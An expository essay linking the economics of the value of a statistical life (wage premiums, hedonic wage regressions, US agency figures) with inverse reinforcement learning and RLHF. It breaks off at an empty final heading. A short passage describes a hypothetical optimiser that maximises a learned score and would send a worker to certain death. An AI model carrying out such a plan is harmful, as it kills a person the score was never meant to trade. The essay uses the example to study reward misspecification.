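# Inferring Values from Choices: What the Economics of Life and Safety Offers Reward Learning

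## Two fields that infer values from choices

Reward learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that infers what people want from what they do. Researchers collect examples of human behaviour, or people's judgments about which of two outputs is better, and fit a numerical goal for a machine to the data rather than writing one by hand. Economists have worked on a narrower version of the same problem for about fifty years. They estimate how much people value their own safety, mainly from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs.

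The two fields use similar mathematics. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares a family of economic models of decisions over time with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The two literatures began independently, but under standard assumptions they arrive at the same formula for how likely a person is to pick each option. Studies of risk and pay mostly use a simpler wage regression, but they also assume that people choose the available option they like best. Economists have had decades to find out where that assumption fails and what can be done about it, and safety regulation depends on the answers.

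### Utility, reward and revealed preference

Economists represent what a person wants with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to options the person prefers. In the simplest version, the numbers show only the order of those preferences. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics, illustrates this with Jill, who lists some foods on lined paper, putting foods she likes better on higher rows and foods she likes equally on the same row. Any numbering of the rows that increases from bottom to top is a utility function for Jill. Utility in this sense is not a measure of pleasure or something Jill seeks.

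The counterpart in AI is the reward function, a numerical score over situations and actions that a learning system treats as what a person wants. For chess, a programmer can write one that gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody has such a formula for scrambling an egg, an example Rawat and Rust take from earlier work on reward learning, so researchers try to learn the score from people who can scramble eggs. The scores have to show how much better one outcome is than another, not only which is better, because a system that weighs a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss needs to know the size of each. An economist who wants an answer in dollars needs the same information.

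A revealed preference is one inferred from what someone chose rather than what they said. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice in order to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). He and his successors showed that an observer can build a complete preference ranking from a person's choices if those choices are consistent enough. Economists have largely kept this technique without adopting Samuelson's definition.

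A choice depends on the person's preferences, their beliefs and the options open to them, but an observer sees only the choice. The *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* chapter illustrates this with Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. His choice set (the options he could in fact have chosen from) included eloping with her, so his choice, taken literally, reveals that he would rather die than elope with Juliet. In another example, Jill would rather have bread but takes a banana because the shop has run out of bread. A worker in a dangerous job may, like Romeo, be unaware of a fact that would change the decision or, like Jill, have no better option. To infer a value from a choice, an observer has to assume something about beliefs and options, and any mistake in that assumption leads to a mistake about the value.

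Economists also ask people what they value, though they use the answers with reservations. These answers are called stated preferences, and they are given with no real purchase, job or risk at stake.

### A worker, $1,000 and a 1 in 10,000 risk

A worker might accept a job that pays $1,000 a year more than an otherwise identical job but carries an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death. The $1,000 is a compensating wage differential, the extra pay a job carries because of an unpleasant or dangerous feature, other things equal. If 10,000 workers accept these terms, together they receive an extra $10 million a year, and on average one more of them dies each year than would have died in the safer job. Economists call this $10 million per expected death the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. Dividing one worker's $1,000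 by the 1/10,000 risk gives the same figure.

These numbers are realistic. *Pricing Lives* (Viscusi, 2017), a lecture by the economist who developed the calculations that US agencies use, works through the same arithmetic. Its real cases include elephant handlers at the Philadelphia Zoo, who were paid an extra $1,000 a year. *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2022) gives a 2019 death rate of 9.7 per 100,000 full-time workers in American construction, or nearly 1 in 10,000, compared with about 4 per 100,000 across private industry. The median of the US estimates it tabulates is a little over $10 million.

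A single acceptance, though, shows only that $1,000 was enough. A worker who would have taken the same risk for $300, and whose own rate is therefore $3 million, would look the same in payroll data. So even if the worker knew the risk and could have taken the other job, accepting shows only that the worker's rate is at most $10 million, while turning the offer down shows that it is above $10 million. The wage gap directly measures the market rate, which matches the preferences of workers who were close to indifferent between the jobs.

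The name "value of a statistical life" (VSL) has caused a lot of trouble. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a web page of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), defines the VSL in terms of payments for safety: if 100,000 people would pay $100 each, on average, to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, the group would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. EPA adds that the $10 million is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. For small changes in risk, economists usually assume that people would pay as much to shed a risk as they would demand to take one on, and Kniesner and Viscusi cite labour-market evidence that the two amounts are equal. Viscusi points out that the VSL matches neither amount when death is certain. It is too low for what a person would demand to accept death, since no sum might be enough, and too high for what a person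 would pay to escape it, since few construction workers could raise $10 million.

The VSL is like a speed. A car doing 60 miles an hour at noon need not be 1,440 miles away at noon the next day, and the rate at which people trade money for small risks need not hold for large ones. EPA has proposed a plainer name, the value of mortality risk reduction, with figures quoted per one-in-a-million chance of death. In those units the worker in the example charges $10 per chance, which is unlikely to be mistaken for the price of a person.

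### The logit choice model

People who face the same options do not all choose alike. A model in which everyone simply takes the best option cannot account for that, so researchers in both fields work with probabilities. The formula they most often use is the logit choice model, which AI researchers call softmax or Boltzmann choice:

P(a) = exp(u(a)/s) / Σ exp(u(b)/s)

P(a) is the probability that the person picks option a, u(a) is the utility of that option, and the sum runs over every option b in the choice set, including a. The scale s sets how noisy the choices are. The probability of picking the best option approaches 1 as s shrinks towards zero, and all the options approach equal probability as s grows.

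Suppose the worker chooses between a safe job and a risky one that pays $1,000 a year more, and would need $800 a year to accept the extra risk. The risky job is then better by $200. If we measure utility in dollars a year and set u(safe) = 0, then u(risky) = 200. With s = 200, exp(200/200) is about 2.72 and exp(0) is 1, so the probability of taking the risky job is 2.72/3.72, or 73 percent. It would be 98 percent with s at 50 and 52 percent with s at 2,000, even though the worker's values are the same in all three cases.

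An observer can use the formula in reverse to infer how workers price the risk. Suppose 73 percent of such workers take the risky job. The logarithm of the odds, ln(0.73/0.27), is about 1, so the premium must exceed the workers' price for the risk by about s. If s is $200, that price is $800 and the VSL is $8 million. If the observer wrongly believes that s is $400, the same 73 percent implies a price of $600 and a VSL of $6 million. To detect the error, the observer needs to see choices at different wages, not just more choices at the same wage, because half of the workers accept when the premium is $800, whatever s is.

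In the economists' derivation, which Rawat and Rust set out, the worker always takes the best option, and the choice looks random only because the observer can't see everything that makes it best, such as a shorter commute or a friend on the crew. If these unseen factors follow a certain bell-like distribution (the Gumbel, or extreme value, distribution), the logit formula follows exactly. Some AI researchers treat the same randomness as error. Others get the formula by choosing, among all models that fit the behaviour, the one that assumes least beyond the data. For a one-off choice like this, every account gives the same probabilities, but the conclusions about people differ. The economists' account implies that the 27 percent who stayed in the safe job had their reasons, while the error account implies that they made a mistake.

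### What the inference is for

Economists mostly want to value policies. Until about 1980, US agencies priced a prevented death at roughly the victim's lost earnings, a few hundred thousand dollars. The White House budget office rejected a proposed rule on hazardous workplace chemicals because, by that measure, its costs exceeded its benefits. In *Q&A* (2026), Viscusi told the journalist Clark Merrefield that replacing lost earnings with the VSL raised the benefits tenfold, and that the administration approved the rule the day after his analysis arrived. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now sets the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year.

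In January 2026 EPA stopped putting dollar values on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, saying its earlier figures had given a false sense of precision. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* replies that EPA had published uncertainty ranges for decades, and that it still puts a figure on industry's costs, which are uncertain too. That seems right, and leaving a benefit out of the total has the same effect as valuing it at zero.

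Economists sometimes need to know people's preferences to judge a policy that has no precedent. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, at rates that have varied little, so past data cannot show directly what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues inferred Danish drivers' preferences from the cars they owned and traded under the high tax, then simulated other tax rates. Gillingham's team found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

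AI researchers want a goal that a system can pursue in situations nobody demonstrated. The largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. Using it to recommend routes improved overall route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same purpose. It fits a reward function to people's comparisons of a model's outputs and trains the model against that function.

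Copying the behaviour directly would be simpler, but copied behaviour can fail when circumstances change. In an experiment by Fu and colleagues that Rawat and Rust recount, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to move by imitation and failed completely once the experimenters disabled two of its legs. A second ant, trained on a reward function separated from the workings of the original body, developed a new crawling gait. This is a good reason to learn the goal, provided it is the right one, but it is weak evidence about human values because the ant only had to move.

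A wrong goal does more damage in a system that acts on it than in a report that people read. EPA describes benefit-cost analysis as one input among many, alongside ethics, law and feasibility, and officials usually compare a handful of options. An optimiser may compare millions and take whichever scores highest. If all the options are equally good, and the estimated value of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of $1 million, the value of the best-looking of four will be overstated by about $1 million on average. Four is the number of regulatory options that EPA compared for its 2014 Clean Power Plan proposal, according to Resources for the Future. The overstatement rises to $3.2 million for the best-looking of a thousand and about $4.9 million for the best-looking of a million, because a wider search finds larger errors even when the estimates are just as accurate.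 Economists who pick the best of many simulated tax rates run the same risk on a smaller scale.

Systematic errors can do even more harm. A system that plans work on building sites might score each plan by the money it saves minus $10 million per expected death, a figure learned from workers like the one above. That score may rank plans sensibly when the risks are around 1 in 10,000. But it also gives plus $1 million to a plan that saves $11 million by sending one particular worker to certain death. The workers' choices don't support that use of the figure, because the workers were pricing small risks. An official who read the plan would reject it, but a system that only maximises the score would carry it out unless somebody had built in something to stop it.

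## How economists turn wage premiums into a value of life

If the United States had spent its entire national product in the early 1990s on preventing fatal accidents, it would have had about $55 million to spend per death. Viscusi (1993), in *The Value of Risks to Life and Health*, uses this figure to show that even a country that cared only about safety could spend only so much to save each life. Economists now set a lower, more sensible limit using an approach that Viscusi credits to the economist Thomas Schelling, who proposed in 1968 that a lifesaving policy be valued at what people would pay for the safety it brings. Adam Smith had noted in 1776 that risky and unpleasant jobs pay more, and in 1976 Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen set out how such wage premiums arise and how to measure them.

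### The market for risky jobs

Safety costs a firm money, because it has to buy guards and harnesses, train people and let them work more slowly. A firm that spends less on safety can pay higher wages and make the same profit, so the wage it can offer rises with the risk of the job. How steeply the wage rises depends on the business. An accounting practice can make its offices nearly safe for almost nothing, while a roofing company would have to spend a lot to prevent the last few falls. Workers also differ in how much extra pay they want for extra risk. Each worker compares the best wage available at each level of risk and takes the job they like best, so the workers who mind risk least tend to end up at the firms where safety costs most.

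Here is a made-up set of best offers for workers with the same skills:

| Yearly risk of death | Yearly pay | Extra pay for the last 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | – |
| 1 in 10,000 | $51,300 | $1,300 |
| 2 in 10,000 | $52,400 | $1,100 |
| 3 in 10,000 | $53,300 | $900 |
| 4 in 10,000 | $54,000 | $700 |

A worker who needs at least $1,000 for each extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death will take the first two steps, which pay $1,300 and $1,100, and refuse the third, which pays $900. A single accepted offer puts only a ceiling on the worker's rate, but an observer who sees the whole menu also knows which step the worker refused, and can place the rate between $9 million and $11 million per expected death.

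In a large market with jobs at every level of risk, the gap between the two bounds closes. The slope of the wage curve at the chosen job then equals the worker's trade-off between money and risk. If the curve were steeper, a slightly riskier job would pay more than enough to make up for the danger, and the worker would move to it. If it were flatter, the worker would give up a little pay for a slightly safer job. The same argument applies to the firm, so the slope also equals what the firm saves by allowing a little more risk.

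The slope matters here, not the total premium. The worker in the example earns $2,400 more than in the safe job for taking a 2 in 10,000 risk of death, or $12 million per expected death. But the worker would have accepted $2,000, so the other $400 is a gain from trading in this market.

The curve does not describe any one person's preferences either. A more cautious worker who needs $1,200 per step would stop at 1 in 10,000, and would want $100 more than the market pays to accept 2 in 10,000. Viscusi points out that the curve would trace workers' preferences if all workers were alike, and firms' costs if all firms were alike. Since both differ, each point gives the trade-off of only the worker who chose it. An economist who used the curve to predict what a cautious worker would demand for a large increase in risk would guess too low.

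The worker's side of the bargain has a formula. Let p be the yearly chance of death, w the wage, U(w) the utility of that wage to a living worker and V(w) its utility if the worker dies, which might come from leaving money to a family. Expected utility is (1 − p)U(w) + pV(w). The extra pay per unit of risk that keeps it constant is

dw/dp = [U(w) − V(w)] / [(1 − p)U′(w) + pV′(w)]

The numerator is what the worker loses by dying. The denominator is the expected value of one more dollar, where U′ and V′ are the marginal utility of money in life and after death. Suppose an extra dollar is worth 1 unit of utility to the living worker and nothing after death, and dying means a loss of 10 million units. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the value of life is 10 million divided by 0.9999, or about $10.001 million. At a risk of one in two, it would be $20 million for the same loss, because the worker would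 have only an even chance of living to spend the money. The value of life is positive as long as the worker prefers life to death and more money to less, even if the worker doesn't dislike financial gambles.

Wages reveal this ratio only near the risk the worker chose, and they don't reveal U and V themselves. Some economists have tried to recover the utility function by assuming its shape and adding a second equation. They also had to assume that regions differ in their industries, such as logging in the Pacific Northwest and oil in Texas, but not in their workers' attitudes to risk. In 1993, Viscusi doubted that such assumptions held well enough to give reliable results, and concentrated on studies that estimate the slope.

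### The wage equation

Economists never see the full menu of jobs open to a worker. They see the job each worker holds, and they use thousands of workers to estimate the curve. Their tool is the hedonic wage model, a regression of wages on job and worker characteristics:

ln(wage) = a + b·risk + controls + error

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so b is the proportional rise in pay for each extra unit of risk. The controls usually include schooling, experience, occupation, union membership and region, and the error term covers everything else that affects a person's pay.

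Without the controls, the regression would often suggest that danger lowers pay. In 2019, American finance and insurance had 0.3 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers and construction had 9.7, yet finance usually pays better. John Stuart Mill observed that the best jobs also tend to be the best paid. People with more earning power can afford to choose safer work, and employers have more reason to protect skilled staff they have paid to train. The regression therefore has to compare workers who could earn about the same but face different risks. According to Viscusi, most attempts before the 1970s failed because economists had only industry averages, which lumped together very different workers and firms. Surveys of individual workers made the comparison possible.

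The regression should also include the risk of injury, because jobs that kill people also tend to injure them. If it omits injuries, it will attribute some of the pay for injury risk to the risk of death. Kniesner and Viscusi use wage studies to value an injury that causes at least one lost day of work at $98,000. On that basis, the 888,200 such injuries in American private industry in 2019 cost $87 billion, compared with $54 billion for 4,907 deaths. Industries like mining help separate the two effects, because mining has one of the highest death rates but an injury rate only a little over half the national average. Many studies also include insurance payments for injured workers, because people accept lower wages for hazardous jobs when those payments are more generous.

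Once economists have b, they convert it into a VSL:

VSL = b × mean hourly wage × hours worked per year × risk unit

The risk unit is the number of workers in the denominator of the risk figure, so it is 100,000 if the regression measures risk in deaths per 100,000 workers. Suppose the regression gives b = 0.002, the mean wage is $25 an hour and people work 2,000 hours a year. One more death per 100,000 workers then raises pay by 0.2 percent, which is 5 cents an hour or $100 a year. Across 100,000 workers, that comes to $10 million. The worker who accepts an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death takes on ten times that increase in risk and earns about 2 percent more, or $1,000 a year. The $25 wage is close to the American median of $24.43 an hour given in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026), a brief from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

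Effects this small are hard to find in payroll data. At b = 0.002, a worker facing the private-industry average of about 4 deaths per 100,000 earns only 0.8 percent extra for the risk, or $400 a year. If jobs with 10 more deaths per 100,000 also paid 1 percent more for some reason the controls missed, such as having to work outdoors in winter, the regression would give b = 0.003 and a VSL of $15 million.

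Taxes also complicate the conversion, because workers compare take-home pay but most studies use wages before tax. Viscusi considers the difference minor for most purposes, because tax scales everyone's pay by a broadly similar factor. This reasoning holds for b, which a flat tax would leave unchanged, but less well for the dollar figure. If the worker pays 20 percent tax, the $1,000 premium is $800 after tax, and the VSL in take-home dollars is $8 million.

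### Counting deaths at work

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics records every fatal work injury in its Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, and uses sources such as death certificates and insurance claims to check that each death was work-related. Earlier studies relied on cruder figures, often a single death rate for a whole industry. Since 2004 most economists who use the census have sorted workers into 720 cells, one for each combination of 72 industries and 10 occupational groups, and assigned each worker the death rate of their cell.

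The difference matters most in industries that employ people in very different jobs. Mining, together with oil and gas extraction, had 14.6 deaths per 100,000 workers in 2019, more than six times the rate in manufacturing. But in the data that Viscusi used to build the cells, clerks and other office staff in mining had a rate of 0.5 per 100,000, while labourers and equipment cleaners faced 1.8 times the industry's average risk. Assigning every worker the industry average would classify a mining clerk's job as one of the most dangerous in the country.

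Smaller cells also have less reliable death rates. The 4,907 deaths of 2019 would come to about 7 per cell if spread evenly, and a cell that averages 7 deaths a year could easily have 4 one year and 10 the next without any change in the danger. Many cells have fewer. Pooling several years of deaths gives steadier rates, and the mining figures for clerks and labourers are six-year averages.

The census counts injuries, so it misses most deaths from occupational disease. A cancer may appear decades after the exposure, and usually no one can tell whether work caused it. Mesothelioma, which asbestos causes, is a rare exception. The VSL from wages is therefore mostly a price for the risk of fatal accidents, though agencies also apply it to deaths from air pollution. Part of this VSL reflects suffering before death, and Kniesner and Viscusi report an estimate of 6 to 25 percent, depending on the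 type of injury. Because the census measures actual deaths, the regression gives workers' own trade-offs only if they have a fair idea of the risks.

### Estimates from jobs, cars, roads and houses

Kniesner and Viscusi tabulate 1,025 estimates of the VSL from 68 articles. Among American estimates that use the census, the median is $11.1 million in 2015 dollars, or $10.2 million counting only each article's preferred estimate. For American studies that use other fatality data, the medians are $4.0 million and $9.0 million, respectively. Better data seem to have raised the typical estimate, although the studies differ in other ways too. In their own calculations, they use $11 million in 2019 dollars, after allowing for selective publication by researchers and journals. Individual estimates vary widely, but around $10 million is a fair central figure from the American wage studies.

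People also trade money for safety outside work. If a car with an air bag sold for $400 more than one without, and the air bag cut the owner's chance of dying by 4 in 100,000 over the life of the car, buyers on the margin would be paying $10 million per expected death prevented. Rohlfs and colleagues, whose study Kniesner and Viscusi describe, compared car prices with the safety benefits when air bags were introduced and estimated a value of $10.5 million in 2015 dollars. Ashenfelter and Greenstone studied the trade between lives and travel time, using the speed limits that different states chose, and found an implied value of $1.54 million per death in 1997 dollars, or roughly $2.3 million in 2015 dollars. That figure reflects what state governments accepted, and drivers might have chosen differently. Housing studies regress house prices on local hazards, such as pollution. They have to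 separate the effect of the risk from everything else that makes a neighbourhood attractive, much as wage studies have to separate the effect of danger from that of skill.

### How US agencies use the VSL

To evaluate a safety rule, an agency estimates how many deaths the rule would prevent, multiplies that number by the VSL, and compares the result with the rule's cost. A rule that cut the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for 10 million people would prevent 100 expected deaths a year. At a VSL of $14.1 million, the yearly benefit would be $1.41 billion, enough to justify a yearly cost of $1 billion.

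Safety rules that seem similar can fare very differently on this test. In figures from the 1980s that Viscusi cites, fire protection in aircraft cabins cost $200,000 per life saved and stronger side doors in cars cost $1.3 million. Workplace limits on asbestos cost $89.3 million per life saved, and a proposed limit on formaldehyde would have cost $72 billion. At a VSL near $10 million, the first two rules are good value, and the other two are not unless they bring large benefits besides the lives saved.

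The $14.1 million is Kearsley's central value for each death that HHS rules prevent in 2026. HHS started from a research review that produced a midpoint of $9.0 million in 2013, and adjusts it upward for inflation and earnings growth, assuming that the VSL rises in proportion to income. The low value is $6.6 million and the high value is $21.5 million. At the low value, the $1 billion rule above would produce only $660 million in benefits, less than it costs.

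The US Department of Transportation has used the same method since 2013. Its VSL has risen from $9.1 million in 2012 to $14.2 million today because the department adjusts for prices and incomes, not because researchers found workers becoming more cautious. EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which is about $12 million in 2025 prices before any adjustment for income.

HHS uses a value per year of life for policies that extend lives by a short and fairly predictable time. An average 40-year-old has 40.7 years left, or 23.1 years after discounting future years at 3 percent a year. Dividing the $14.1 million value of a prevented death by 23.1 gives $611,000 per year. A policy that gave 1,000 people one more year each would therefore have a benefit of $611 million, compared with $14.1 billion if the agency counted each person as a death prevented. Viscusi has tried to estimate the value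 of a year directly from wages. The abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026) gives a range of $600,000 to $800,000 at the same discount rate and reports that the direct method produces higher values than division. HHS's figure is at the lower end of that range.

Agencies generally use one VSL for people of all ages. In 2024, however, the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that put the VSL for people under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult figure, to test how much its results depended on the choice of VSL. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the commission objected that the value would halve on a child's eighteenth birthday, and that the evidence came from only four stated-preference studies, all about illnesses rather than dangerous products. Those are good objections to the number.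 But the commission now assumes that the VSL is the same for children and adults, and wage studies can't support that either, because young children don't choose jobs for pay.

The largest change of 2026 is EPA's decision to stop putting a dollar value on reductions in fine particles and ozone. Resources for the Future notes that most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades have come from fewer deaths from these two pollutants. EPA (2026) announced the decision in its analysis of a rule on gas turbines, which it estimates will save turbine operators a net $34 million to $87 million by 2032. It reports the rule's effect on nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants, only in tons, so readers can't compare that effect with the savings. EPA expects the rule to add up to 88 tons of emissions in 2027 and cut up to 296 tons in 2032.

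EPA lists the valuation of deaths among its uncertainties, but most of its objections are about steps that come before the VSL is applied. One objection is that it had often used a single national figure for the benefit of avoiding a ton of pollution, although a ton does more harm upwind of a city than in empty country. That criticism is reasonable and supports better modelling. Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, agrees that the estimates could improve but objects to omitting them in the meantime. Her example is EPA's recent standard for fine particles, which EPA estimated would have costs of $590 million and benefits of more than $22 billion in 2032. The costs would exceed the benefits only if EPA had overstated the benefits by a factor of about 37. Even if all the benefits came from the VSL, halving it would still leave $11 billion.

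Viscusi told Newsday that giving expected lives saved a value of zero was "unprecedented", and that EPA would undermine the case for all health, safety and environmental regulation if it stopped measuring risks to life. So far the effect has been narrower. HHS published its new values in March 2026, two months after EPA's change, and the Transportation Department's latest guidance took effect the same month. Researchers outside EPA still value the deaths it leaves out. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that repealing federal standards for cars and power plants would cost about $780 billion through dirtier air, in addition to climate damage.

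## How reward learning turns behaviour into a reward function

The wage equation treats a job as a single choice and includes only its current pay and risk. But a choice can also change someone's later options. A year of roofing might qualify a worker for a safer job, and a driver who turns left at one junction faces different turns at the next. Reward learning began with problems of this kind, so its standard model includes the effect of each choice on later options.

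### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process models a series of decisions. At each step, the person is in some state, such as holding a particular job or driving along a particular road, and picks one of the actions available in that state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function scores each action in each state, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

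Suppose a worker wants $1,200 a year to accept an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death, but the risky job pays only $1,000 more. If only this year mattered, the worker should refuse. Now suppose that a year in the risky job leads to a year in a safe supervisor's post that pays $500 extra. With a discount factor of 0.95, that $500 is worth $475 today, so taking the risky job leaves the worker $275 better off after allowing for the risk. An analyst who ignored the second year would see the worker accept and conclude that the worker's VSL was at most $10 million, when it is $12 million.

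The general calculation uses two quantities. V(s) is the value of being in state s, counting everything that follows, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in that state:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

Here r is the reward, β is the discount factor, p is the transition probability, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For someone who always takes the best action, V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) among the available actions. This is the Bellman equation. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes r as given and searches for the policy that earns the most reward, whereas IRL infers r from behaviour.

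### Matching what people do

The inverse problem goes back to Rudolf Kálmán's 1964 work on control systems, but AI researchers took it up after Ng and Russell set it out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and worked out every reward function that would make it so. There are always many, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good. They suggested picking a reward function that separates the observed policy as clearly as possible from worse ones.

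Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to imitate an expert without identifying the expert's reward function. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. If a learner's routes have the same average miles and turns as the expert's, both earn the same average reward whatever the weights are. The learner can therefore do about as well as the expert without knowing the weights. This is enough for a robot that only has to copy a driver, but not for an economist who wants to know the weights themselves.

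Real drivers also miss turns and change their minds, so no sensible reward function makes all their routes optimal. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) stopped requiring the routes to be optimal. Many probability distributions over routes have the same average features as the observed trips. Ziebart's team chose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as widely as the data allow. This distribution is a logit choice model over whole routes, in which a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

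The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights. It works backwards from the destination to find how someone with those weights would behave, then forwards from the start to find how much of each feature that behaviour would produce. It raises a feature's weight if the real trips contain more of that feature than the predicted ones, and lowers it if they contain less. It repeats these steps until the predicted and real totals match.

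The same procedure works on a one-step problem. Suppose 7,311 of 10,000 workers take a risky job at a premium of $1,000, and the noise scale is $200. If the workers' price for the risk were $900, the model would predict 6,225 acceptances, which is too few, so the price must be lower. A price of $700 gives 8,176, which is too many, and $800 gives the observed number. The $800 price also makes the observed choices as likely as possible, the usual criterion in economics for fitting a choice model.

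Ziebart and colleagues tried their method on 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They described the city's 300,000 road segments with 22 features, such as road type, speed and the sharpness of turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4 percent for a model that picked the fastest route. They also converted the weights into seconds of driving. Drivers treated each extra road segment, for instance, like 1.4 more seconds of driving. These figures resemble the VSL because they express the value of one thing in units of another. Dividing one weight by another also cancels the noise scale, which affects every weight equally.

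The 2008 method suits road maps, where each turn has a predictable result. It is less suitable when outcomes are uncertain, because the entropy it maximises includes randomness in outcomes as well as in people's choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this creates a bias towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. With a noise scale of $200, the bias would add $139 to the appeal of a job whose outcome depended on a fair coin flip, but only about 20 cents to the appeal of a job with a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, counts only the randomness in people's choices. By 2022 it was the most popular form of IRL.

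Researchers have since replaced the hand-picked features with neural networks. Guided cost learning, from 2016, also saved time by improving the predicted behaviour only a little after each change to the reward, instead of solving the whole problem again as earlier methods did. Adversarial methods train one network to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and train the learner to make the two harder to distinguish. An adversarial method produced the reward function that let the simulated ant crawl on its remaining legs.

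### The same equations from economics

The economist John Rust had arrived at the same formula in 1987, in a study of when a bus company replaced its engines. Rust started from Daniel McFadden's logit model of one-off choices and extended it to decisions over time. As before, each action has a factor that only the person sees, but the person now takes the action for which Q plus this factor is largest. If the factors are fresh, independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, then

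π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

V(s) = σ ln Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

The first line gives the probability that the analyst sees action a in state s. The noise scale is now written σ, because s stands for the state, and both sums run over all available actions b. The second line is the soft Bellman equation, which replaces the largest Q in the ordinary Bellman equation with a smoothed maximum. As σ shrinks towards zero, it becomes the ordinary equation.

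Rawat and Rust show that maximum causal entropy IRL leads to the same two lines. In that model, the person receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus of σ times the entropy of their choice at every step, and there are no hidden factors.

The equivalence is easy to check for a worker whose risky job is worth $200 a year more than the safe one on everything the analyst can see, with σ also at $200. The worker takes the risky job 73 percent of the time, so the visible reward averages $146.21 a year. The soft value V is $262.65, which is $116.44 higher. In Rust's model, the difference comes from the unseen factors, since the worker takes the safe job in years when something about it makes up for the lost $200. In the maximum entropy model, the difference is the bonus for randomness.

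The methods for fitting the two models also match. Rust's algorithm tries a set of weights, solves the soft Bellman equation, calculates how likely the data are under those weights, and adjusts them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, this adjustment has the same formula as in maximum causal entropy IRL. Both fields also face slow computation, because the equation must be solved again for each set of weights. Economists have worked on shortcuts since 1993, when Hotz and Miller estimated the choice probabilities directly from the data and used them to avoid most of the repeated solving.

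The soft value is higher when more options are available, and this affects predictions. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The soft Bellman equation gives each route a probability of one third. An older method, which applied the logit formula at each junction and ignored the randomness of later choices, gives the separate route 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. Ziebart and colleagues argue that this is a flaw because equally good routes should be equally likely. That is reasonable if the routes are distinct. But if the two overlapping routes differ only in the last block, drivers probably think of them as one, and the older method's prediction seems better.

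The two fields now borrow from each other, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) cover them together. In a 2026 study that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee and colleagues used an adversarial method from AI to learn what readers of serial fiction want, and included the text of each chapter in the state. They then simulated different prices, as an economist would. In the simulations, charging for the most engaging chapters and leaving weaker ones free kept more people reading and raised revenue.

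### Reasons, mistakes and a taste for randomness

The shared formula leaves open whether people's choices vary because of reasons the analyst can't see, as economists assume, or because of mistakes. The model of drivers' routes in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) follows the economists' account and includes maximum entropy IRL as a special case. Gleave and Toyer present the entropy bonus mainly as a way to model people's random mistakes. Taken literally, the bonus means that people like to randomise, but Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why they would. Rawat and Rust point to a third explanation, from Matejka and McKay, in which learning about the options takes effort, so people choose with incomplete information. For one-off choices, this explanation can also produce the logit formula.

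The reason the worker sometimes chose the safe job matters once a machine acts on the reward. Suppose software chooses the worker's job each year and always picks the risky one, because its visible reward is $200 higher. If the worker's safe choices were mistakes, the worker's average rises from $146.21 to $200, a gain of about $54 a year. If the worker had good reasons for them, the average falls from $262.65 to $200, a loss of about $63 a year. The choices and the fitted reward function are identical in both cases. Real data surely contain both reasons and mistakes, and the formula can't separate them.

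### Learning from 110 million trips

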